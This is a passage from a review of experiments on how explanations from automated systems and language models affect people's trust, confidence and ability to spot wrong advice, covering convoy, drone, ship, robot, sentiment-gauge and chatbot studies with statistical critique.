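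*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of level 2 information at the US Army Research Laboratory. In the first experiment, 60 people each supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested a new route six times in each of three half-hour missions, and two of the six suggestions were wrong. Messages from a commander gave participants enough information to spot the wrong ones, for example by reporting that a hazard on the original route had cleared. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the mission.

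One group saw only that the agent recommended a new route. Another also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent received the report supporting it.

In the first experiment, the map showed possible hazards only on the current route, and participants knew only that the alternative was at least as safe. In the second, 60 other people did the same task with a map that showed possible hazards on both routes. The agent's reasons were also much longer, because they listed every hazard on both routes and how much weight the agent gave each one.

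| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| First experiment: right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| First experiment: trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Second experiment: wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Second experiment: right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
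| Second experiment: trust (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, a short reason cut the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 54% to 19%. People still accepted 91% of the right ones, so they had not simply become more suspicious of the agent. Adding the age of the report to the message raised acceptance of wrong suggestions to 44%, reversing most of the improvement. Both changes were statistically significant.

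The people who saw only the reason made the best decisions but trusted the agent least. Their trust ratings were significantly lower than those of the people who also saw the age of the report. A designer who had measured only trust would have picked the explanation that led to worse decisions.

Wright and colleagues think the reversal happened because the added detail, the age of the report, was ambiguous. A six-hour-old report might be outdated or still accurate, and an operator who can't tell which may let the agent decide. This explanation is more convincing than the extra length, which is very unlikely to have caused the reversal because the addition was only a few characters long. People who saw the report's age also felt less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason, so they don't seem to have had too much to read.

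### What changes when operators know more

In the second experiment, none of the differences between the three groups was significant. People accepted few wrong suggestions whatever the agent told them, perhaps because a better map helps people spot wrong suggestions, as a good explanation does. But they also rejected about 30% of the right suggestions, compared with less than 10% in the first experiment. Their total scores were 13.2 to 13.4 out of 18, lower than any group's score in the first experiment (14.1 to 15.7).

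A measure called d-prime helps to show what happened. If $H$ is the share of right suggestions that people accept and $F$ is the share of wrong ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that $z(0.5) = 0$. People who accept right and wrong suggestions equally often score 0, however trusting they are. Like the area under the curve, d-prime measures discrimination, but it works with plain yes-or-no decisions.

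Among people who saw no reason, d-prime calculated from the group averages was about 1.4 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. The better map made people harder to persuade, but hardly any better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Among people who saw a reason, d-prime was about 2.2 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second, so the short reason worked much better than the long list. These comparisons are rough because each experiment had its own participants, and the second changed both the map and the explanations. People also had two sets of hazards to compare, which may have made the decisions harder.

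### A drone task in which more detail helped

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a better outcome. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. A decision aid called the Recommender suggested one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

In half the missions, students saw how heavily the aid weighted each criterion, which is roughly level 1. In the other half, they also saw charts of how it had calculated each vehicle's scores, including the predicted effects of rain and other conditions, so the information covered all three levels.

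| | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| D-prime | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Time taken for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The charts seem to have helped the students tell right advice from wrong. Their acceptance of right advice rose from 86% to 91%, while their acceptance of wrong advice barely changed, from 28% to about 27%. Every difference in the table is significant except the one for wrong advice. If the students had only become more willing to accept advice, the same rise for right advice would have come with a rise to about 37% for wrong advice.

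With more detail, the students' overall accuracy rose modestly, from about 82.5% to 86.5%. They had scored about 83% working alone in practice rounds, so the aid gave them no visible benefit when it showed less detail. They still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice, even though the charts showed where the aid had gone wrong.

Half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, but this made no overall difference to their accuracy. When the aid was highly confident, they accepted more right advice (91%, compared with 87%) and more wrong advice (36%, compared with 26%). The label changed how readily they agreed but, unlike the charts, did not help them tell right advice from wrong.

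The charts probably succeeded where the age of the report failed because they made the aid's mistakes visible. If the aid had ignored rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart, so a student could find the error by comparing the two. RoboLeader's supervisors could not use the age of a report to find errors this way. The students also had only one task and learned the right answer after every mission, which real operators seldom do.

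*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* summarises earlier experiments with similar tasks, which had mixed results. In experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) and Tatasciore and Loft (2024), more detail helped people tell right advice from wrong, mainly because they accepted more of the right advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the aid. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that more detail made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and worse overall at telling right advice from wrong.

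Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told people how reliable the aid was before each set of missions. More detail helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable, perhaps because they saw little point in checking. This is worrying for systems that are usually right, because their operators may skim the explanation on the rare occasion when it would reveal a mistake.

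More transparency still helps on average. In a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, cited in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), it produced a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. It also made people depend more on the automation, which can raise accuracy without helping them catch mistakes.

### Slower understanding on ships

Professional navigators seem able to use a lot of detail if they have time to read it. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and shallow water. They saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, with four levels of detail about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

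More detail improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload. It was especially useful in complex traffic, which otherwise made the system's reasoning harder to understand. But when the display also showed that reasoning, the navigators took longer to work out what the system had decided and what it planned to do.

The display may have worked well partly because the researchers designed it around the job. According to the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, they observed and interviewed 11 navigators before developing the display in workshops with five. A few more seconds of reading may be acceptable on a ship that has several minutes to change course, but would be much more dangerous in a car about to brake. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in time-critical uses. Their experiment tested how well navigators understood the system,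 so it does not show whether they would have overruled it at the right moments.

Explaining the system before the journey begins can avoid the delay. Pharmer and colleagues tried this with 72 students, who steered a simulated ship with help from an aid that was right about 87% of the time. Before they started, the students learned that the aid took account of safety, efficiency and the rules on which side ships should pass. They followed its advice more often than students in an earlier experiment, who followed it 71% of the time, and they steered more safely as a result.

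That comparison has a serious weakness, because the researchers changed the aid as well as the instructions. The earlier version ignored the passing rules, and students often rejected advice that broke them. They may have followed the new version more because it gave advice they already agreed with. To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the new aid, an experiment would have to give everyone the same aid and explain it to only half of them.

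## When did a full explanation do worse than none?

People can become less confident that a system acted correctly when they read every reason for its action. The clearest evidence comes from Winikoff's experiment with a pancake robot and a rescue drone. Winikoff expected explanations to raise people's confidence, but in two of six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident than people who read none, although the systems had done nothing obviously wrong.

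### Building an explanation from a tree

Software produced the experiment's explanations, and Winikoff then put them into English by hand. The software works from a goal-plan tree, which sets out everything an agent can do. The agent's main goal is at the top and branches into smaller goals, which end in single actions. For some goals the agent must complete every branch, and for others it chooses one. The agent can take some branches only under a certain condition, such as having money to spend at the coffee shop.

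To explain an action, the software collects desires, beliefs and preferences. Desires are the goals above the action in the tree. The software leaves out goals that only offer a choice, because "get coffee" is less informative than "get kitchen coffee". Beliefs are conditions that made the action possible or ruled out an alternative. Preferences, which Winikoff calls valuings, cover the available alternatives that the agent ranked lower.

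The software also leaves out conditions that the agent had to bring about itself. For example, if an agent goes to the shop and buys coffee, its explanation does not give being at the shop as a reason for buying it.

The list gets shorter when someone asks a contrastive question, meaning why the agent did one thing instead of another. The software finds the lowest point in the tree where the paths to the two actions separate, which is where the agent chose between them. It then leaves out goals and conditions that both paths share, as well as the reasons for choices higher up the tree. It also leaves out the conditions for earlier actions, because Winikoff assumes that people ask about the first action that surprised them and accept the ones before it.

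In the coffee example, the full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" covers where to get coffee and whose card to use, while the contrastive answer covers only the choice of card.

| Reason for fetching its own card | Why the full answer includes it | What the contrastive question does |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is kitchen coffee | It is the goal above the action | Drops it, since a borrowed card serves the same goal |
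| The agent has its own card | The action requires it | Keeps it |
| A staff card is available | Kitchen coffee requires one | Drops it, since this holds for either card |
| Ann is not in her office | This rules out her coffee | Drops it, since it concerns where to get coffee |
| Its own card ranks above a colleague's | A colleague's card was available too | Keeps it |
| Kitchen coffee ranks above shop coffee | The agent had money for the shop | Drops it, since it concerns where to get coffee |

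If the questioner doesn't name an alternative, the software compares the real action with every action that could have replaced it, and keeps any reason that separates the real action from at least one of them. The answer can therefore be longer, and it may address an alternative the listener never had in mind.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much the filter shortens explanations. Each tree had at least 20 goals and actions, up to five levels and up to five branches per goal. The software produced a full explanation for each action and a contrastive one for each possible alternative. As full explanations grew beyond ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same, probably because a bigger tree mostly adds goals and choices higher up, which the filter removes. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for two trees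 from a competition for agent software, one for controlling a lift and one for planning deliveries.

### Six scenarios

Winikoff received 161 responses through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed 104 of them. The analysis left out 30 people who had failed at least one attention check, such as a statement that autonomous systems should be made out of cheese, and another 27 who had given inconsistent trust ratings. The averages in the paper imply that 35 of the 104 read full explanations, 34 read contrastive ones and 35 read none.

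Each participant read three scenarios about the robot and three about the drone. A scenario described the situation and what the system did, then gave the explanation, if there was one. In one robot scenario, the robot had no mixer and mixed the ingredients by hand. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I do not have a mixer." The full explanation gave two goals before that reason, first "I want to make pancake mix" and then "I want to make pancakes".

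After each scenario, participants answered the questions about trust and correctness. At the end, everyone saw the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios side by side and chose which they preferred.

The full explanations contained only three to seven reasons, and the longest was about 50 words. The experiment therefore did not test very long explanations, which the contrastive filter shortens most.

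### Lower confidence in sensible actions

People who read contrastive explanations trusted both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042) more than people who read full explanations did. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more or less trust than no explanation. The table gives median scores, from 1 to 5, on the longer trust questionnaire.

| | Contrastive | None | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
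| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The last column has two figures because the paper reports the medians for full explanations twice, with the two systems' values swapped the second time. Full explanations rank last in either version.

The effect on people's belief that the system had acted correctly varied between scenarios. The next table lists the significant differences in that belief and the number of reasons in each explanation.

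| What the system did | Reasons in full and contrastive versions | Version people preferred | Belief that the action was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 and 1 | Contrastive | Lower with full than with contrastive |
| 2. Robot mixed by hand | 3 and 1 | Contrastive | Lower with full than with contrastive |
| 3. Robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | 4 and 1 | Full | Lower with full than with none |
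| 4. Drone flew to a charging station | 4 and 1 | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| 5. Drone handed over supplies | 7 and 3 | No clear preference | No significant difference |
| 6. Drone flew to the depot | 7 and 2 | No clear preference | No significant difference |

Full explanations did worse than no explanation in scenario 3 (p = 0.010) and scenario 4 (p = 0.012). The scenarios probably differ less than they appear to in the table. In scenarios 3, 4 and 5, the difference between full and contrastive explanations was not quite significant, with p values between 0.069 and 0.079.

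Some of the doubt is hard to understand. In scenario 1, a robot had taken ingredients out of a cupboard. At least 12 of the 35 people who read the full explanation did not answer "yes" about the robot, compared with at most 5 of the 34 who read the contrastive one. These counts follow from the average answers, 2.34 and 2.85, if "yes" counted as 3, as it apparently did. The survey form numbered "yes" as 1 and "unsure" as 3, so Winikoff presumably recoded the answers. Otherwise nearly everyone in the contrastive group would have been unsure about an ordinary action, which is very unlikely.

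In the two scenarios where full explanations lowered confidence, people still preferred them to contrastive ones, but they were not given the option of choosing no explanation. The contrastive explanations in those scenarios also left out the obvious reason for the action. In scenario 3, the explanation mentioned only that the robot had a spatula, because the alternative in the software was to flip the pancake by tossing it. Participants never saw that alternative, and anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have wanted to know that the first side was ready. In scenario 4, the contrastive explanation did not mention that the drone's battery was low.

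Winikoff also found no significant difference in how people rated the quality or level of detail of full and contrastive explanations. A designer who asked users only for these ratings would have missed the difference in trust.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

All six actions were meant to be sensible, so more trust was always better. The experiment could therefore detect undertrust but not overtrust, and it could not measure whether an explanation helped people tell right actions from wrong ones. Contrastive explanations might raise trust just as much when the robot makes a mistake, such as putting salt in the pancakes instead of sugar.

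People who read no explanation could usually still work out why the system had acted as it did, because the description of the situation included the main reason, for example that the robot had no mixer or that the drone's battery was low. The full explanation therefore added little. An operator who sees a drone suddenly change course would have no such description and might find the same explanation useful.

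Trust was not significantly lower with full explanations than with none, although Winikoff's discussion describes it as reduced. The significant drop was in people's belief that the system had acted correctly, in two scenarios. Full explanations could still have a real effect on trust, because an experiment with about 35 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. Winikoff had measured people's general trust in technology at the start. Adjusting for it would have made smaller differences easier to detect, because it correlated with their trust in the robot (0.52) and the drone (0.38).

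The two significant drops are not conclusive either. Winikoff corrected the p values for comparing three groups but apparently not for testing six scenarios, and neither drop would remain significant after correcting for that too. Still, two values this low out of six would be surprising by chance. The odds would be about 1 in 450 if the scenarios were independent, but the same people answered all six, so the actual odds are less extreme.

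Two full explanations significantly lowered confidence compared with no explanation, and each gave only four reasons. The two longest gave seven each and did not significantly lower it, so length does not explain the drops. Wording may have mattered more. In scenario 3, the robot gave wanting to cook pancakes and wanting to make pancakes as separate reasons. In scenario 4, the drone had agreed to guide a responder and then flew off to recharge. One of its reasons was that it had received no new requests, which may have reminded readers of the request it was already putting off.

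In the two longest explanations, the drone also misstated its task, saying it was to guide the first responder when it had agreed to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions did not mention the task. Participants rated their trust in the drone after reading about all three of its actions, so the mistake may account for some of the difference between full and contrastive explanations. It cannot account for the stronger of the two results, the difference in trust in the pancake robot.

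People who read an explanation also had more work to do than those who read none. Before judging each action, they answered nine questions about the explanation, including whether it was complete and whether it showed how accurate the system was. Answering so many questions about an explanation's faults could have made them more critical. But the contrastive group answered the same questions and showed no significant drop, so the questions cannot be the only cause.

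The study also excluded 27 people for inconsistent trust ratings, which is a smaller concern. They gave those ratings after reading the explanations, so if full explanations made some people's ratings inconsistent, the rule might have removed those people. However, the three groups ended up almost the same size, which suggests that none lost many more people than the others.

### Children who ignored explained advice

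*Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2019) also found that children with type 1 diabetes followed a virtual robot's suggestions less often when it explained them. Kaptein's thesis, *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (2020), describes the same experiment in more detail. The 48 children were 6 to 14 years old and used the system for two and a half to three months. They met a physical robot in hospital and took home a tablet with an animated version of it.

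The tablet listed four activities, such as a quiz or a video about diabetes, and the robot suggested the top one. Sometimes it gave no reason. At other times it mentioned something the child would learn, phrased either as an aim ("I want you to learn") or as a feeling ("It would make me happy if you learn"). Each child got all three versions in rotation.

On average, children followed 23% of the suggestions that came without a reason, 7% of those explained by an aim and 11% of those explained by a feeling. Explanations had no significant effect on how many quiz questions the children answered or how often they asked for another tip about diabetes. They could also tap a question mark to get an explanation, but few did so often.

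This result is much less certain than the percentages make it look, because the comparison includes only 15 children. The type of explanation had a significant effect overall (p = 0.037), but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation after correction for three comparisons. Kaptein then combined the two kinds, and the difference between 9% with any explanation and 23% without one was significant (p = 0.011). Because that was an additional test, its result is better treated as a reason for further research than as confirmation.

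Kaptein offers three possible reasons for the drop. The children may have skipped the longer text and chosen activities more or less at random, they may have thought they already knew what the activity would teach, or the explanation may have made them stubborn. Random choice doesn't fit the numbers well, because a child who picked at random from four activities would choose the suggested one 25% of the time, which is close to the figure without explanations and far above the 9% with them. But children could also reject a suggestion by closing the list, so random choice could still explain the drop if those who saw longer texts closed the list much more often.

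The explanations were not very good either. Many activities served several learning goals, and the software mentioned one of them at random. Kaptein gives the example of a video that could help a child recognise low blood sugar, talk to friends about diabetes or start eating more vegetables. A child might easily have heard about a goal that did not interest them or that they had already reached. All the explanations were also about goals, which may suit adults better. In an earlier experiment in the thesis, with 19 children and 19 adults, the adults preferred explanations based on a robot's goals over those based on its beliefs significantly more strongly than the children did.

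A drop in compliance can mean that the explanation worked, for example if a child skipped a quiz because the robot had named something the child already knew. Kaptein makes this point, but the experiment did not record whether the suggested activity was the best choice for each child, so it cannot separate sensible rejections from mistaken ones.

### Details that make a system look less accurate

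Explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system by revealing how unsure it is. *What Are You Hiding?* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) cites an experiment by Lim and Dey (2011) with a location-sensing app and a sound-sensing app. Explanations improved people's impressions of apps that were very certain of their conclusions, but harmed impressions of apps that acted appropriately while showing low certainty. Some of that harm may be deserved, since an app that is right this time but only 50% sure will often be wrong.

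Springer and Whittaker tested a different kind of detail in the E-meter, an online gauge that rates how positive or negative writing is. They asked 41 people to write at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience. Everyone saw the gauge move as they typed. Some also saw each word light up in a colour that showed how it affected the rating. Afterwards, everyone rated the gauge's accuracy from 1 to 7.

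The effect of the colours depended on whether the gauge agreed with the writer. Springer and Whittaker fitted this equation to the ratings:

$$A = 6.99 - 1.74V - 1.41T + 1.06\,TV$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy rating, and $T$ is 1 for people who saw coloured words and 0 for the rest. $V$ is the mismatch, in points on a seven-point scale, between the gauge's rating and the writer's own view of the text. When the two match, the equation predicts that colours lower the accuracy rating from 7.0 to 5.6. When they differ by three points, it predicts that colours raise the accuracy rating from 1.8 to 3.5.

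The published figures may contain a mistake. The standard error listed beside the 1.41 is much too small for its p value of 0.007. If the 1.41 and the 1.74 are swapped, along with their standard errors, the p values roughly fit. The colours would then lower an accurate gauge's score by 1.7 points instead of 1.4, and the overall pattern would stay the same.

If people were rating the system in general, the lower scores they gave with the colours were reasonable, because the model behind the gauge explained only a quarter of the variation in people's moods when its developers tested it. But if they were rating a single reading, the colours made their ratings worse. Without colours, the ratings closely followed the mismatch between the gauge and the writer (a correlation of −0.90). With colours, the correlation was only −0.18, which was not significant, so a high score no longer indicated a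 close match.

The written comments suggest one cause. People who saw the colours could find faults in individual words even when the overall rating was right. The model had learned from the diary entries of 164 other people, so its word associations did not suit everyone. One participant wrote, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green." The accuracy question did not ask people to ignore such details, so those who saw colours were in effect rating dozens of word labels as well as the gauge.

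In a larger experiment in *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 74 people used the gauge both with and without coloured words. Before trying the gauge, they expected the version with colours to be slightly more accurate. After using both, 37 people preferred each version, and they trusted the two about equally. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, but a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions.

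A correct detail can also look like an error. In follow-up interviews, several students objected that the gauge treated the word "I" as slightly negative. Springer and Whittaker point out that the model was right, since people use "I" more when their mood is low. Other students saw more green words than red ones and could not understand why the overall rating was negative. They had assumed that the gauge only counted words, but one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones.

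Hiding the details also had a drawback. About a quarter of the people who preferred the plain gauge thought it took the whole text into account, but both versions used the same model, which judged each word separately.

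## Do longer explanations make people too confident?

Full explanations made people less sure of Winikoff's robot and drone, but longer explanations from a language model seem to make people more confident in its answers. Steyvers and colleagues found this effect in the main experiment on the question. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Nine versions of each explanation

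The 301 participants each read 40 answers from a model and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the model's default explanation. In the second, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and stated certainty. Each response began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, followed by a long explanation, a short one or no reasons, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The table shows the median number of words.

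| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 115 | 64 | 95 |
| Short | 34 | 24 | 24 |
| No reasons | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Each participant saw a question only once, but across participants each question appeared about equally often in all nine versions. The model's answers were therefore equally accurate at every explanation length, so any difference in confidence had to come from the explanations.

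People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after none. Steyvers and colleagues report this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if an effect exists and if it does not. The factor was 25 for long over short explanations and above 100 for short ones over none. The effect is therefore probably real, but Bayes factors don't measure its size, and the paper gives the average confidence ratings only in a chart.

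Discrimination, measured by the area under the curve (0.5 is chance), was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons. The Bayes factor for that difference was 0.23, so the data were about four times as probable if length made no difference to discrimination as if it did.

Both areas are low partly because the researchers varied the model's stated certainty independently of its accuracy. The model was about as likely to sound sure of a wrong answer as of a right one, which misled anyone who relied on how sure it sounded. Long explanations might be more useful alongside statements of certainty that match the model's accuracy.

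The long and short explanations also differed in content. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. Its long "not sure" explanation began with a doubt but ended with reasons for the answer. The short version gave the doubt and then named a different answer as correct. Readers had good reason to be more confident after the long version, so some of the effect may come from content rather than length.

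### Were people overconfident?

Steyvers and colleagues do not report calibration error for each length, so it is unclear whether the longer versions improved or worsened calibration. But people who read the default explanations, which had no length limit, clearly overestimated the models on the multiple-choice questions.

The next table compares people's confidence with the model's. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence is the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants did not see these numbers.

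| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve: model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Area: people, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Area: people, certainty matched to the model's | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Calibration error: model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
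| Calibration error: people, certainty matched | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did after reading the default explanations. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic did no better than everyone else. For GPT-3.5, their area under the curve was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

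The calibration errors should be interpreted more cautiously because the researchers chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, which made them harder than usual for some models. GPT-4o-mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who expected it to be right 85% of the time would have been well calibrated on the larger sample but overconfident by 22 percentage points in the experiment. Even so, people's calibration error for trivia was only slightly worse than the model's. The discrimination result is more worrying because the choice of harder questions does not explain why people did so much worse than the model on the same questions.

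### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, in which the model sounds sure only when its own confidence is high. If $p$ is the model's confidence, the rule picks the wording $s$ as follows:

$$s = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & \text{if } p \leq \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \leq \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

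For GPT-3.5, the thresholds $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ were 0.65 and 0.75, so its answers would be worded as sure only when the model's confidence was above 75%.

The researchers simulated this rule instead of having people use a model that followed it. They kept the ratings from the second experiment where the wording happened to fit the rule and discarded the rest. Both calibration and discrimination were better in the ratings they kept than with default explanations, as the table shows.

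They chose the thresholds that gave the best results on those same ratings, which probably makes the rule look better than it is. But that choice can't explain all of the improvement, because averaged over every pair of thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the area was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, still better than with default explanations. They got similar results from another 81 people, who read default explanations that the model had rewritten to sound either more sure or less sure.

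The improvement probably came from the statement of certainty, not from the reasons. People's confidence depended strongly on whether the model sounded sure, so when the wording reflects the model's real confidence, people's ratings reflect it too. A reader could benefit from that wording without following the explanation.

UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, announced that such tools can be trained to help users judge uncertainty, but the researchers did not train any model in the experiment. They also found no improvement in participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions, even when the wording followed the rule. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does little to help people who have no better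 answer, though it could help those who can look it up.

### Would newer models give the same result?

All three models are now old, but the finding about length mainly concerns readers. People with little knowledge of a subject took a longer explanation as a sign that the answer was right. A better model would not necessarily change that habit, though it could make it less harmful. Newer models may also write explanations whose flaws are easier or harder to spot, so the results on how well people tell right answers from wrong ones need repeating.

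The matching rule needs replicating even more, because it works only if the model's confidence predicts whether it is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six recent models on a narrow task about guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong. This does not refute the rule, which uses internal probabilities rather than stated confidence, but a designer would have to check that those probabilities predict whether the model is right for each new model and task.

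Seeing a model's stated confidence can also make people too confident. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants' confidence rose most when they saw both a model's answer and its stated confidence. That group's accuracy rose from about 62% to 70%, while its average confidence rose from about 69% to 85%.

No one seems to have directly replicated the length experiment yet. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) still relies on it alone for the claim that wordy explanations make people more confident without improving their judgement. The paper also cites all 301 participants as support, although only 179 saw explanations of different lengths.

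Related studies give mixed support. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked people which of two answers from an AI search system they found more trustworthy. Many chose the objectively worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how people and models grade answers in many languages, found that human graders slightly favoured longer answers, but this preference was weaker when the answers differed by more than 100 words.

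In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), on the other hand, the length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how much people's confidence changed. But length was not varied deliberately. Tailoring the answers to the user added 21 words, far fewer than the 80 or so that separated GPT-3.5's long and short explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) did not isolate length either. It found that explanations made people rely on an AI more, largely when its predictions were wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate.

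In ordinary use, a long answer may signal a mistake. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses tended to be longer than right ones for nearly every model it tested. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that using length alone to detect made-up answers often worked as well as more sophisticated methods. Harder questions may produce both longer answers and more mistakes, so asking a model to be brief would not necessarily make it more accurate. But readers who trust answers because they are long would often be trusting wrong ones.

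### Is there a best length?

If long explanations make people too trusting and short ones give them too little to check, a medium length might work best. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result of this kind. The researchers gave 24 professionals 15 questions from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking, each with an answer from GPT-5. Each answer contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. The researchers made seven of the 15 answers wrong by changing the conclusion but not the analysis.

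Participants judged whether each answer was correct. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers afterwards divided them into thirds by length. The table shows a statistical model's estimates of how often participants judged correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer was wrong | 24.5% (12.7 to 42.2) | 54.2% (36.2 to 71.3) | 30.7% (16.9 to 49.1) |
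| GPT-5's answer was right | 71.5% (53.3 to 84.7) | 81.1% (72.2 to 87.6) | 79.5% (54.2 to 92.7) |

People could not tell right short answers from wrong ones, accepting 71.5% of the right ones and 75.5% of the wrong ones. They did best with medium-length answers but still caught only about half of the wrong ones.

This is weak evidence that medium length is best. The intervals for wrong answers are wide and overlap, and there were only seven wrong answers, an average of two or three per length. Each question also had an answer of only one length, so the short, medium and long answers were to different questions. The result would look the same if one or two of the medium-length questions were easy, or if their altered conclusions stood out. The statistical model allows for differences in difficulty, but with so few questions it cannot separate difficulty from length. A better test would give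 different people the same answer at different lengths, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

The planted errors were also unusual because the conclusion contradicted the analysis. A careful reader could notice the contradiction, and some participants did. One wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Others may have called the whole answer correct because they agreed with the analysis. When a real model makes a mistake, its reasoning often supports the wrong conclusion, so there may be no contradiction to notice.

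Friedman and colleagues recorded only whether people thought the answer was correct, not how confident they were, so their results do not show that long answers made anyone overconfident. They do suggest that brevity alone does not protect people. Similarly, in a study by Palod and colleagues, people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem seemed most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a brief summary of the model's reasoning.

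### Older studies of too much and too little

The idea that a moderate amount of explanation is best predates chatbots. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 students in an online course who had graded each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for graders who were too harsh, too lenient or unreliable. One group read a single sentence about their grade, a second also read how the adjustment worked, and a third read all this and saw the original grades. All the students then rated their trust in the grading from 0 to 6.

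| | One sentence | Method explained | Method and original grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed students, trust was highest with the middle amount of information. But Kizilcec compared disappointed students with satisfied ones at each amount, and did not test whether disappointed students' trust differed from one amount to another. The amount of information had no significant effect on trust overall. Explaining the method seems to have closed the gap between disappointed and satisfied students partly because satisfied students trusted the grading less.

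The third group saw more information, but also a different kind. Kizilcec suggests that the original grades may have drawn attention back to the disappointing result. The study did not check whether the adjusted grades were fair, so it cannot show which group's trust was most justified.

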